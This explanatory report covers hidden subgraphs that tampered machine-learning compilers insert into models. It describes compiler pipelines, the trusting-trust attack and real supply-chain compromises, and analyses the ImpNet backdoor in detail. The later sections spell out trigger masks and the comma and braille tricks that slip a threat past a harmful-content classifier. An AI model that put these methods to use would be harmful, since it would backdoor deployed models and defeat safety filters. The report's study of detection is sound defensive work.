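# Hidden subgraphs inserted by machine-learning compilers, and their detection by graph comparison

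## What happens to a model between its source and the program that runs?

A machine-learning compiler translates a trained model into fast code for a particular chip. Developers write and train models in a framework such as PyTorch, which is designed more for convenience than speed, and the compiled version then runs on a phone, a car or a server. If an attacker has tampered with the compiler, it can add a hidden subgraph, a few extra operations that have no effect until a chosen pattern appears in the input and then replace the model's answer with the attacker's. Inspecting the original model won't reveal these operations, because they are only in the compiled version. One defence is to compare the original model with the compiled file and account for anything extra. But a compiler that has not been tampered with also changes a great deal, so the comparison is of little use to anyone who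 does not know which changes are normal.

In this report, the source model is the architecture and trained weights as the developers wrote and checked them. The compiled artifact is the file that the compiler produces for deployment. The toolchain is the exporter, compiler, libraries and runtime that together turn the source model into a running program.

### The model as a graph

Compilers represent a model as a computation graph. Its nodes are operations, such as a multiplication, and constants, such as a trained weight. Its edges carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers, from one node to the next. A subgraph is some of these nodes together with the edges between them.

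For a case study, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled a model that fits on one line:

f(x) = ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0

As a graph, (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 has five operations (multiplication, addition, subtraction, square root and division) and four constants. Chen and colleagues count only two operators, because frameworks group arithmetic into larger units. 0.1x + 0.3 is a linear layer, and the rest has the form of batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a stored mean and divides by the square root of a stored variance. The number of nodes in a model therefore depends on how much arithmetic each node represents.

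### From PyTorch to machine code

*IRModule*, a tutorial for the open-source compiler Apache TVM, follows a somewhat larger model from its source to the program that runs. The model has two layers. The first turns 784 numbers into 256, a function called ReLU sets any negative values among them to zero, and the second layer turns the 256 into 10.

The model begins as a Python program. According to PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025), the exporter traces the program on sample inputs and records only the tensor operations. It flattens nested modules into a single graph that contains no Python, and turns the weights and biases into inputs of that graph. Each node is stored with the source line that produced it, which helps match nodes to code later.

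TVM reads the exported graph into an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the model that the compiler uses between source and machine code. Most compilers have several IRs. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds. A graph IR describes the computation graph, an operator IR adds explicit parallelism and memory allocation, and a backend IR is the language of whichever tool emits the machine code. Translating a model to a level closer to the hardware is called lowering.

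In TVM's graph IR, the two-layer network consists of seven operator calls. Each layer has three, a transpose of its weights, a matrix multiplication and an addition, and the ReLU is the seventh. When TVM lowers the graph to operator IR, each call gets a function that expresses its arithmetic as loops. The first matrix multiplication, a single node in the graph, becomes three nested loops that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products.

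The compiler then performs operator fusion, which merges neighbouring operations into one kernel, a compiled function that the hardware runs as a unit. TVM combines the first layer's multiplication and addition with the ReLU, and the second layer's multiplication with its addition, so seven calls become four. Fusion reduces memory traffic and overhead. Apache TVM's *Operator Fusion* explains that separate kernels must each be launched and must write their results to memory for the next one to read, while a fused kernel passes them along directly. One fused group can hold up to 256 nodes. The two transposes remain in the tutorial because the weights are still inputs to the graph, so the compiler does not have their values and cannot transpose them in advance.

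For an ordinary processor, TVM then emits IR for LLVM, a general-purpose compiler toolkit, which produces the machine code. For an Nvidia graphics chip, TVM first runs another pass that distributes the loops over parallel threads, then emits CUDA code. According to Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture*, TVM leaves low-level work such as register allocation to these downstream compilers. A user who trusts the compiled artifact therefore trusts at least two compilers.

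OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* describes much the same steps for XLA, which compiles models from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. PyTorch's own torch.compile works just in time, while the program is running, and passes the graphs it captures to TorchInductor, PyTorch's default code generator. ONNX Runtime takes models in ONNX, an open file format for graphs, and mostly rewrites the graph without generating new code for the operators.

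| Step | TVM | XLA | torch.compile | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | Relax, imported from PyTorch or ONNX | StableHLO, converted at once to HLO | FX graphs, captured from the running Python program | ONNX graph |
| Graph optimization | constant folding, dead-code removal, fusion | fusion, merging of duplicate operations, choice of memory layout | fusion within TorchInductor | constant folding, removal of redundant nodes, fusion |
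| Code for the operators | TensorIR, then LLVM IR or CUDA | LLVM IR or Triton | Triton on graphics chips | ready-made kernels for each kind of hardware |
| What runs | kernels called by a small virtual machine | an executable with a fixed list of steps | kernels called from Python | the optimized graph |

torch.compile may not produce a single graph to inspect. When it reaches code it cannot trace, it falls back to ordinary Python for that code and resumes tracing afterwards, so one model can become several partial graphs. The exporter stops with an error instead, because it is meant to produce a complete graph that a user can save and load elsewhere.

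### What an honest compiler changes

When Chen and colleagues compiled their one-line model with TVM, they got back

C(x) = 0.1x + 0.2

The new weight is 0.1/√1.0 and the new bias is (0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0. The compiler gets these values partly by constant folding, which means computing anything that depends only on constants, such as √1.0, once in advance instead of for every input. It also uses algebra to absorb the subtraction and the division into the linear layer. Two of the five operations remain. The constants 0.3 and 1.0 are gone, and there is a new constant, 0.2, that appears nowhere in the source. These changes involve no tampering, and ONNX Runtime applies the same kind of rewrite to image models when it folds batch normalization into the convolution before it.

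Non-malicious compilers also add nodes. XLA assigns each operation a layout, the order in which a tensor's numbers are stored in memory, and inserts a copy to convert between neighbouring operations that have different layouts. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* also lists a pass that replaces one reshape with a short chain of transposes and reinterpretations, and a fusion pass that may duplicate an operation so that each operation that uses its output has its own instance. A later pass merges some of these duplicates.

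A few optimizations change the function that the model computes. ONNX Runtime can replace GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with an approximation that takes less computation, and it also uses an approximation in one of its fusions for language models. On a standard question-answering test, the exact and approximate versions of one such model scored within 0.02 points of each other, at about 87. The approximation is harmless in practice, but it rules out the simplest test, which is to reject any artifact whose graph or arithmetic differs from the source. A detector has to distinguish a malicious compiler's addition to 0.1x + 0.2 from all of these legitimate changes.

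### Why the last digits move

The expression 0.1x + 0.2 equals the source function exactly in mathematics, but only approximately on a computer. The common 32-bit format for real numbers has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, and the processor rounds every intermediate result to the nearest number that fits. Because of this rounding, the order of operations matters, and (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

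The running example shows this at x = 2. The source program adds 0.2 and 0.3, gets 0.5 after rounding, then subtracts 0.1 and gets 0.40000001. A compiler that folds the constants in the same 32-bit arithmetic stores 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.20000002. The compiled program adds 0.2 to that and gets 0.40000004. Both answers differ slightly from 0.4 because of rounding, although neither program has a bug.

Lower levels of the toolchain also reorder arithmetic. One processor core adds a long list of numbers in order, while two cores each add part of the list and then combine their totals, so the rounding differs. In Apache TVM's tutorial, the same two-layer network is given the same input on a processor and a graphics chip, and its first output value is −0.09658325 on the processor and −0.09658316 on the graphics chip. The tutorial's correctness check allows a difference of 0.001, roughly ten thousand times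 the difference between these values.

Chen and colleagues measured how compilation changed the outputs of three image classifiers, using torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime on both kinds of hardware. They ran 100 test images through each model before and after compilation. The largest deviations were between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and the predicted label never changed.

What that result establishes depends on what "the same" means. Writing M for the model before compilation and C for the model after it, Chen and colleagues define three standards:

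- *Semantic equivalence*: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x.
- *Decision equivalence*: M and C choose the same label for every possible input, though their scores may differ.
- *Observable decision equivalence*: M and C choose the same label on a finite sample of inputs.

All the compilers failed the strictest standard and passed the weakest. Nobody can test decision equivalence directly, because there are too many possible inputs, and a sample of 100 ordinary images is very unlikely to include the one pattern that an attacker has picked. (Rounding differences can themselves carry an attack, as Chen and colleagues go on to show with unmodified compilers.)

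### A graph with a runtime, or one binary

Whether anyone can read the compiled model depends on the form in which it ships. The version of TVM that Clifford and colleagues used offered two forms. In graph mode, it wrote the top-level graph to a plain-text JSON file and compiled only the functions that the graph calls. A runtime on the device then interpreted the file and called the functions. In ahead-of-time mode, TVM compiled everything, including the sequence of calls, into one library of machine code.

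Many current systems fall between these. TVM's present virtual machine is an interpreter with four instructions (call, return, jump and branch) that calls compiled kernels to do all the mathematics. An XLA executable contains machine code, a list of steps for the runtime and a plan of memory use. It often contains the optimized graph too, but only for debugging. ONNX Runtime normally optimizes a model each time it loads one, and saves the optimized graph to disk if the user asks.

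An artifact is far easier to check if it ships as a graph than as a single binary, because a checker must first reconstruct the binary's graph from machine code. Clifford and colleagues chose ahead-of-time mode for their demonstration backdoor for that reason. A readable graph lists which kernels run and in what order, but a kernel labelled as a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU could contain further instructions without any change to its label.

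### Backdoors and where they sit

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph or an odd spacing of common words. The model should behave normally on every other input so that its owner doesn't notice the backdoor.

Researchers usually score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For a compiled classifier C,

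attack success rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[argmax C(xᵢ ⊕ t) = y*]

where N is the number of test inputs, xᵢ ⊕ t is the i-th input with the trigger t added, and y* is the label that the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the model picks y* and 0 otherwise. The sum includes inputs whose correct label happens to be y*, so a clean model does not score zero. With ten equally common classes it scores about 10%, and that is the baseline for judging a reported rate. Clifford and colleagues pair this measure with the benign accuracy decrease, the accuracy that the model loses on clean inputs once the backdoor is in place.

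An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's training data, weights or graph, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025). To poison the data, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples, often with false labels, so that ordinary training teaches the model the wrong association. A weight backdoor comes from altering the trained numbers, for instance by fine-tuning the model towards a malicious goal. A graph backdoor consists of extra operations, such as a branch that tests for the trigger and overrides the output when the trigger is present.

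Unlike the others, the last kind survives retraining. Childress and colleagues report an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. A backdoor in the graph still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for one that came from poisoned data fell below 2%. The malicious branch remained because retraining changed only the weights.

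A hidden subgraph inserted by a compiler is a backdoor added to the model's graph after training. Auditors who check the data, weights and source architecture would correctly pass the model, because the backdoor does not exist yet. Comparing the source model with the compiled artifact would reveal the added subgraph, but not a backdoor that came from poisoning of the developers' own data, because both versions would contain it.

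## Who could tamper with a model compiler, and has it happened?

Programmers knew about tampered compilers long before anyone compiled a neural network. The classic account is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to put a backdoor into a program without leaving a trace of it in any source code.

### Thompson's compiler

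Thompson changed the C compiler so that it miscompiled the Unix login command, which checks a user's password. When the compiler recognised the source code of login, it produced a program that accepted both the user's real password and one password that Thompson knew, so he could log in as any user.

Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have found the malicious code, so Thompson needed to remove it from the source but keep it in the compiler binary. He could do that because the C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next.

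He used a harmless example to explain how a compiler can contain something that its source does not. Suppose its developers want to add the symbol \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler does not recognise \v, so the first version of the new source has to contain the number 11. Once the developers have compiled and installed that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v, and the installed compiler will translate it correctly. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

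Thompson did the same with malicious code. He added a second pattern, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both patterns into the output. The inserted code has to include a full copy of itself. That is possible because programmers can write a program that prints its own source, and such a program can carry any amount of other code along with it. The attack then takes four steps:

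1. Add both patterns to the compiler's source and compile it with the normal compiler.
2. Install the result as the official compiler.
3. Delete both patterns from the source, which is now clean again.
4. Wait. Whenever someone compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, the second pattern matches, and the new compiler contains both patterns again.

According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally. A string in the backdoor gained one byte each time the compiler compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the file growing and rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which happened to remove the backdoor. Attackers have since infected other ordinary compilers. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, cites Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

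The first half of Thompson's attack carries over to machine learning almost unchanged, with a model in place of login and a trigger in place of the known password. The self-reproducing half does not, because a model compiler doesn't compile itself: the source of TVM and XLA is largely C++. To hide the tampering from people who read TVM's source, an attacker would have to infect the C++ compiler that builds TVM or, much more simply, distribute a TVM binary that does not match the source. (Diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first, is a defence against the self-reproducing kind.)

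### Where an attacker could get in

Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the compiler, or at least the part that serves one kind of hardware, and describe three ways to gain that control. Childress and colleagues also consider a malicious exporter, and Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, a malicious runtime extension.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What the victim can still inspect |
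|---|---|---|
| Precompiled model | the whole compiled artifact | only that artifact, unless the publisher also releases the source model |
| Compiler binary | every compilation that the victim runs with it | the source model and the artifact, and the compiler itself only with great effort |
| New backend or optimization pass | compilations for one chip, or those that use the pass | the source model, the artifact and the new code, if the project insists on source |
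| Exporter | the graph file that goes into the compiler | the source model and the exported graph |
| Runtime extension | tensors in memory while the model trains or runs | the data, the source model, the artifact on disk and the installed package |

Precompiled models are common, since any app that ships with a model contains one compiled at least partly in advance. Clifford and colleagues concede that a dishonest publisher could just as easily plant a backdoor in the weights, though a backdoor in the graph is harder to detect and remains after retraining.

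A victim who compiles their own model is better off because they can compare the result with a trustworthy source model. But they may have downloaded the compiler as a binary, found it already installed on a device, or used a company that compiles and deploys models for others. Clifford and colleagues expect a tampered compiler to work against most such users, since modern compilers are very complex and proprietary ones are hard to audit.

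An attacker can also try to get the insertion code into a compiler that people already trust by hiding it in a useful contribution, such as support for a new chip. Whether this works depends on how carefully the project reviews contributions. Some projects may accept binary files that nobody can read, and some may only test contributions on normal inputs, where a hidden subgraph is designed not to change the results. With MLIR, a framework for building compilers, the attacker may not even need the main project's approval, because users can add dialects (sets of operations and types) from outside its own code and could add a malicious one without realising it.

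A malicious exporter adds nodes when it converts the trained model to a format such as ONNX. The compiler itself need not be compromised, because it faithfully compiles a graph that already contains the backdoor. If the defender uses the exported file as the trusted graph, both sides of the comparison contain the extra nodes and the comparison won't reveal them, so the trusted graph must come from before the export. Childress and colleagues add that developers rarely check the deployed model against the one they validated. Inspecting the graph by eye is a poor substitute, since only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected subgraph in a user study by Langford and colleagues, which the survey cites.

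Runtime extensions exist because no runtime can support every accelerator by itself. ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and others let outside packages register as graph optimizers, operators or hardware backends, and for speed these packages work directly on the tensors in memory. Rahaman and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes one under a plausible name such as onnx-accelerator. Users install it to make their models faster, and it runs with their ordinary privileges. What it can access depends on the runtime. During training in ONNX Runtime, it can read and change the weights and the gradients used to adjust them. In Nvidia's TensorRT, a plugin receives only the inputs it has declared. A valid signature doesn't protect users, because it only confirms who published the package.

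### How the trigger reaches the model

The attacker does not need access to the victim's machine after inserting the backdoor. Deployed models usually process input from outside, so the attacker can supply the trigger as an ordinary user. Clifford and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that screens text for harmful content. To get a threatening message past it, the attacker writes the message so that the word "and" appears at particular intervals. The same backdoor also responds to blank braille characters, which look just like spaces in many typefaces. The attacker can insert these into any existing text, but they are easier to catch because a defender can search for odd characters.

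When the input is an image, the attacker has to control particular pixels. This is easy on a website that accepts uploads but much harder if the images come from the victim's own camera.

The five positions also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. Someone who publishes a precompiled model knows exactly what it does and can choose a trigger to suit it. Someone who tampers with a compiler, a backend or an exporter has to write insertion code that works on models they have never seen, and then find out where those models are in use. Rahaman and colleagues describe a runtime extension that shares a secret, agreed once in advance, with an outside partner. The partner can add marked examples to public training data for the extension to detect during training, and can later send the trigger to the finished model.

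### Compromises that have happened

Attackers have reached positions like these several times. The case closest to a model compiler happened in December 2022, and PyTorch published an account of it. PyTorch's nightly versions (daily test builds) depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. The package supplied Triton, the language in which torch.compile writes its code for graphics chips. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which Python's installer normally fetches software. The installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's server, so people who installed a nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

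When a program imported Triton, the fake package collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, which often contain passwords. It also read SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries, the requests that normally look up internet addresses. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied any malicious intent and reported deleting the data. Clifford and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that the threat they describe is real. It is good evidence that an outsider could replace part of a model compiler's toolchain on users' machines, but the payload, as PyTorch described it, did not tamper with models.

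The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, did not involve machine learning, but it most resembles a compiler that inserts hidden operations. Andres Freund discovered the attack after noticing that remote logins used an unusual amount of processor time. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one crucial line was present only in the release archives that Linux distributors download, not in the public source repository. That line started a hidden script during the build. The script extracted malicious code from files that looked like test data and changed the build instructions so that the finished library included it.

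The script acted only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux machines that used particular build tools, and only during the building of a Debian or RPM package. Freund suspected the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, the library redirected a function that the login server uses to check keys. This raised the time for one failed login from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. Freund had not yet worked out what the code looked for in a login attempt, but thought it probably let an attacker in or allowed them to run commands without logging in. He thought the developer who had added the files was more likely a participant than a victim.

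In December 2024 an attacker compromised the Ultralytics Python package, which recognises objects in images and had 61 million downloads. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the attacker proposed two changes to the project and put commands in the branch names, which the project's automated build system then ran. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the malicious code entered the package through a cache that the build used. Two versions of the package downloaded a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. After the developers published clean versions, the attacker used an old access token to upload two more malicious ones. The first of these sent environment variables and a list of files to an outside address, and the second installed another miner. Some users found out when Google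 Colab, a service that runs code in the cloud, banned them for suspected abuse.

One of the files the attacker edited was model.py, which defines the Ultralytics model class. The new code started the miner whenever a program created a model. The attacker could therefore have changed the network as it was created, but mined cryptocurrency instead. Schulz and colleagues found no indication that the attack had involved a malicious model.

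An attacker compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling language models from different providers, on 24 March 2026, according to the project's *Security Update* (2026). Rahaman and colleagues date the compromise to 2024. The project's source repository contained no malicious code. The attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The payload searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

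LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build pipeline. According to a report on the wider campaign, quoted in Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, a bot stole an access token from Trivy on 28 February, and the clean-up left some access in place. Three weeks later a group called TeamPCP used that access, and within five days the campaign had spread through five software distribution systems, the fifth of which was PyPI.

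None of the four payloads altered a model's graph. They targeted credentials, computing time and access to servers, all of which an attacker can use or sell immediately. A hidden subgraph is useful only to an attacker who is targeting a particular model and can later send it an input containing the trigger, so it is unsurprising that ordinary criminals preferred the other targets.

Still, these cases are weak evidence that nobody has tried to tamper with a model compiler. Freund investigated because logins were slow, and Ultralytics users because they had lost their accounts. A few extra operations in a graph produce no suspicious network traffic and need very little processor time, so nobody would notice them in the same way. Attackers can also use credentials stolen from one project to get into another, as seems to have happened with Trivy and LiteLLM, and a model compiler could be compromised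 this way too.

### Has anyone found an inserted subgraph in a public model?

Childress and colleagues write that the security company Protect AI has provided "the first confirmed examples of such compiler-level insertions in the wild". They say that exporters added hidden branches to models that people then uploaded to public sites. But elsewhere in their survey they write that no public analysis has demonstrated a working trigger for these branches, and that they consider the models suspicious, not confirmed exploits. The sources they cite support only this more cautious statement.

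Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) covers the company's scans of models on Hugging Face, a site where people share them. By 1 April 2025 its scanner, Guardian, had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That total includes every kind of issue, such as archives that can write to the file system when a user loads them, and model files that can run code. Guardian flags the ability to run code as a risk even if the author meant no harm. In their introduction, Childress and colleagues wrongly present the total as a count of subgraphs that resemble backdoors.

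Protect AI gives no separate figure for architectural backdoors and names no model that contains one. The survey quotes the company as having "identified additional architectural backdoors", but in the original those words introduce an item about extending the detector from ONNX files to other formats such as TensorFlow's, not a report of newly discovered backdoors.

The survey cites Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* for the word "confirmed". The cited page is a help page for PAIT-ONNX-200, the scanner rule that reports an architectural backdoor in an ONNX model. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* carries the same explanation. The explanation defines such a backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output" and gives the example of an imaginary bank whose model reads cheques. It does not identify an infected model, a tampered exporter or a trigger,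 or describe how the scanner decides which graphs to flag.

Without the rule, nobody outside the company can estimate how often it is wrong, but there is reason to expect many false alarms because parallel paths are normal in neural networks. Many image models have skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers and rejoin the main path later. Childress and colleagues call these perfectly benign. A scanner that reads only the exported file has no source model to compare it with, so it cannot check which paths the developers intended.

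The survey's other examples do not show that an attack took place either. It lists structural backdoors from TrojAI, a US government programme, among its real-world incidents, but TrojAI's models are a benchmark for testing detectors. It also mentions 269 real ONNX models whose graphs leaked data between users with inputs in the same batch. The leak came from misuse of an ordinary operator, and there is no sign that anyone introduced it deliberately.

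The evidence shows only that a scanner flagged some public models, and some developers have disputed the results. On Hugging Face, hugging-joe, in *security warning on model.onnx*, asked Minish Lab about a Protect AI warning that one of its models contained an architectural backdoor. The lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive, probably due to its models' unconventional design, and linked to the code that had exported the file. The lab was judging its own work, but anyone can read the code. Schulz and colleagues, who work for a competitor, HiddenLayer, concluded that Guardian had also been wrong about several Ultralytics models, though that was a different type of alert, triggered by an ordinary function call. Models from large companies get flagged too. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026) records a PAIT-ONNX-200 alert from a scan in July 2026, with the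 status "Suspicious".

The only flagged file that Childress and colleagues name is SoccerTwos.onnx, and they do not specify whose. SoccerTwos is a practice exercise in Unity's ML-Agents toolkit in which simulated players learn football, and different people have uploaded their own results. Hugging Face marks six files as suspicious in vldnechai's *poca-SoccerTwos* and four in SD403's *poca-SoccerTwos*. Palo Alto Networks' scan results for two more exercises from the toolkit, *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* (2024) and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* (2024), also show PAIT-ONNX-200 alerts. It is much more likely that the toolkit's normal export produces a graph that triggers the rule than that several learners uploaded backdoored exercises, though this is only an inference from the pattern of alerts.

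In vldnechai's repository, the ONNX files are marked suspicious, while the PyTorch checkpoints with the same numbers in their names are marked safe. PAIT-ONNX-200 applies only to ONNX files, so a checkpoint could never receive that alert, and the difference does not show that the exporter added anything. To check whether it did, an analyst could export the checkpoint again with a trusted copy of the toolkit and compare the new graph with the flagged one. If the flagged path appears in both, the original exporter did not insert it.

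## How does a compiler add a hidden subgraph?

The main demonstration is ImpNet, which Clifford and colleagues first described in 2022 and published in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They changed the TVM compiler so that it added a hidden subgraph to a model while compiling it.

### The inserted operations

In the tampered graph, the input goes to the original model, as before, and also to a new part called the backdoor detector. The detector produces a value Q, which is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The graph then combines two answers:

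output = (1 − Q) · M(x) + Q · a

Here M(x) is the original model's answer and a is the attacker's. For a classifier, each is a list with one score per label, and the highest score in a is for the label the attacker wants. When Q is 0, the second term is zero and the output is M(x). When Q is 1, the first term is zero and the output is a.

A programmer would normally write this choice as an if statement. Clifford and colleagues get the same effect by "casting and multiplying". A cast converts the detector's true or false result to 1 or 0. The rest is multiplication and addition, which every neural network already contains. Childress and colleagues describe the added subgraph as a branch, but the compiled model always runs both paths. On a triggered input, it still runs the original model, then multiplies that model's output by zero.

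This arithmetic leaves clean outputs unchanged to the last digit, because multiplying by 1 and adding 0 involve no rounding. Honest optimizations often do change the last digits, so a hidden subgraph can disturb clean outputs less than the compiler's normal work does. (The extra nodes could still affect which of their neighbours the compiler fuses, and so change the rounding indirectly.)

The weights stay the same too. Clifford and colleagues point out that a malicious compiler could also tamper with them, but ImpNet works without this. The subgraph uses only the model's input and final output, so the attacker doesn't need training data or knowledge of what the model's layers compute. If the developers retrain their model and recompile it with the same compiler, the new version gets the same backdoor.

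### The running example with a backdoor

An honest compiler turns the one-line model of Chen and colleagues into 0.1x + 0.2. Suppose an attacker wants the compiled model to answer 9 whenever x is 7. The tampered compiler adds a value t, which is 1 when x = 7 and 0 otherwise, and produces

g(x) = (1 − t)(0.1x + 0.2) + 9t

The honest graph has two operations and the tampered one has eight:

| Operation | In the honest graph? | Value at x = 6 | Value at x = 7 |
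|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply x by 0.1 | yes | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2. Add 0.2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3. Compare x with 7 | no | false | true |
| 4. Cast the result to a number, t | no | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Subtract t from 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 5 | no | 0.8 | 0 |
| 7. Multiply t by 9 | no | 0 | 9 |
| 8. Add the results of steps 6 and 7 | no | 0.8 | 9 |

At x = 6, the source model and the tampered model both output 0.8, so f(6) = g(6). At x = 7, the source model outputs f(7) = 0.9 and the tampered model outputs g(7) = 9. The tampered graph still contains the source model's constants, 0.1 and 0.2, unchanged. The compiler has added three more: 7 for the trigger, 9 for the attacker's answer, and the 1 in 1 − t.

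The compiler's normal optimizations won't remove the extra operations. Constant folding applies only to values that never change, and t depends on the input. Dead-code removal deletes operations that have no effect on the output, but here the output depends on all eight.

This backdoor is weak because anyone who tried the whole numbers from 0 to 10 would find it. A practical trigger must be so unusual that neither normal use nor a deliberate search will produce it. It must also be easy for the attacker to put into an input without attracting attention.

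### A trigger made of repetition

Before text reaches a language model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. The tokenizer often runs outside the compiled model, so the compiler cannot determine which number stands for which word. That makes it hard to build a trigger around one rare word. Clifford and colleagues chose a trigger that depends only on the positions at which some token repeats, whatever that token is.

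The attacker picks a mask, which is a fixed row of ones and zeros. An input contains the trigger if, somewhere in it, one token appears at every position that the mask marks with 1 and at none of the positions marked with 0. More formally, let the input be x₁, …, x_N and the mask s₁, …, s_M. The trigger is present if there is a token A and an offset j, between 0 and N − M, such that for every i from 1 to M

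xⱼ₊ᵢ = A if sᵢ = 1, and xⱼ₊ᵢ ≠ A if sᵢ = 0

In an example from a poster by Clifford and colleagues, the mask 1001001 matches the phrase "and it works and is versatile and", in which the first, fourth and seventh words are all "and" and the other four are not.

A detector can check for this pattern in four steps:

1. Take every stretch of M consecutive tokens in the input.
2. Within each stretch, write 1 for each token that equals a reference token and 0 for each one that does not. If the mask begins with 1, the reference can be the first token of the stretch.
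3. Compare the resulting row with the mask. The stretch matches if all M positions agree.
4. Set Q to 1 if any stretch matches.

The detector that TVM compiled seems to work much like this. Clifford and colleagues took apart a tampered model and found three extra functions, whose names refer to a sliding window, a fused sequence of "subtract, equal, cast, equal, all", and "any".

The mask in their text demonstration has eight ones, separated by 9, 2, 2, 6, 1, 4 and 9 other tokens, so the whole pattern is 41 tokens long. In the 2022 version of the paper by Clifford and colleagues, the input is a threat to attack buses, trains and government buildings that contains the word "and" eight times. The model correctly classifies it as harmful. The attacker then adds a comma before the fifth "and". The comma counts as a token, so the gap before that "and" grows from five tokens to six, the text matches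 the mask, and the model classifies the threat as harmless.

The blank braille characters work through the same mask. When such a character joins two words, the tokenizer replaces the result with a general token for unknown words. By joining words at the right places, the attacker can make this token repeat in the required pattern. Clifford and colleagues joined words in eight places in a passage from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that describes a beating, and the model stopped classifying it as harmful. They could use the same compiled model as for the threat because the detector accepts any repeated token.

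The compiler therefore doesn't need to know which tokenizer the model uses. The attacker needs to know it to write the triggered text, because the gaps are counted in tokens and a different tokenizer may split the words differently.

For images, the mask is a 10-by-10-pixel block of ones and zeros, with a separate layer for each of the three colour channels. The attacker finds a patch of that size with little contrast and calculates its average red, green and blue values. The attacker then sets each pixel's value in each channel to the average where the mask has a 1, and to one step away from the average where it has a 0. If the average red is 143, for instance, every red value in the patch could be 143 or 144. Nobody would see the difference, but the detector can find it with just an exact equality test.

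In the paper's example, the patch is on a cat's front left foot. The compiled model labels the original photograph a tabby cat and the altered one a lion. A version of the patch with strong, visible contrast also triggers the model, because the mask specifies which values are equal, not what they are. The faint version must reach the model intact, but JPEG compression or added noise could destroy it.

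### How hard is the trigger to guess?

Clifford and colleagues measure this by the trigger's entropy, which they define as the number of successful yes-or-no guesses someone would need to work out the trigger if they already knew its general style. With n equally likely triggers, the entropy is log₂ n bits.

For the text trigger, they assume that a defender knows how many gaps there are, Q, and the largest possible gap, K. (This Q is a count, unrelated to the detector's output.) They also assume that two "and"s are never adjacent, because that would look odd, and that each gap is equally likely to be any length from 1 to K. There are then K choices for each gap and K^Q patterns in total. The demonstration has K = 9 and Q = 7, so

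entropy = log₂(9⁷) = 7 × log₂ 9 ≈ 22.2 bits

In the image trigger, each colour value in the patch either equals the average or does not, which gives one bit per value:

entropy = 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits

Three hundred bits correspond to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible masks, far too many to search. Twenty-two bits correspond to 4,782,969 patterns, which a defender who could run 1,000 texts a second through the classifier could try in about 80 minutes.

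Clifford and colleagues call ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", meaning that someone who can only run the compiled model and look at its outputs won't find the backdoor. They argue in part that even a defender who knows the style of trigger cannot search for it. This argument is convincing for images but not for this text trigger, and elsewhere in the paper they say only that 22 bits are enough to "fend off a casual defender".

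An attacker could easily make the text trigger harder to find by adding gaps to the pattern. Each added gap multiplies the number of possible patterns by nine, so the same search would take about 6,500 years with 15 gaps. Sixteen "and"s would look strange in a short message, but an attacker could use the braille characters to put a pattern of that length in ordinary text.

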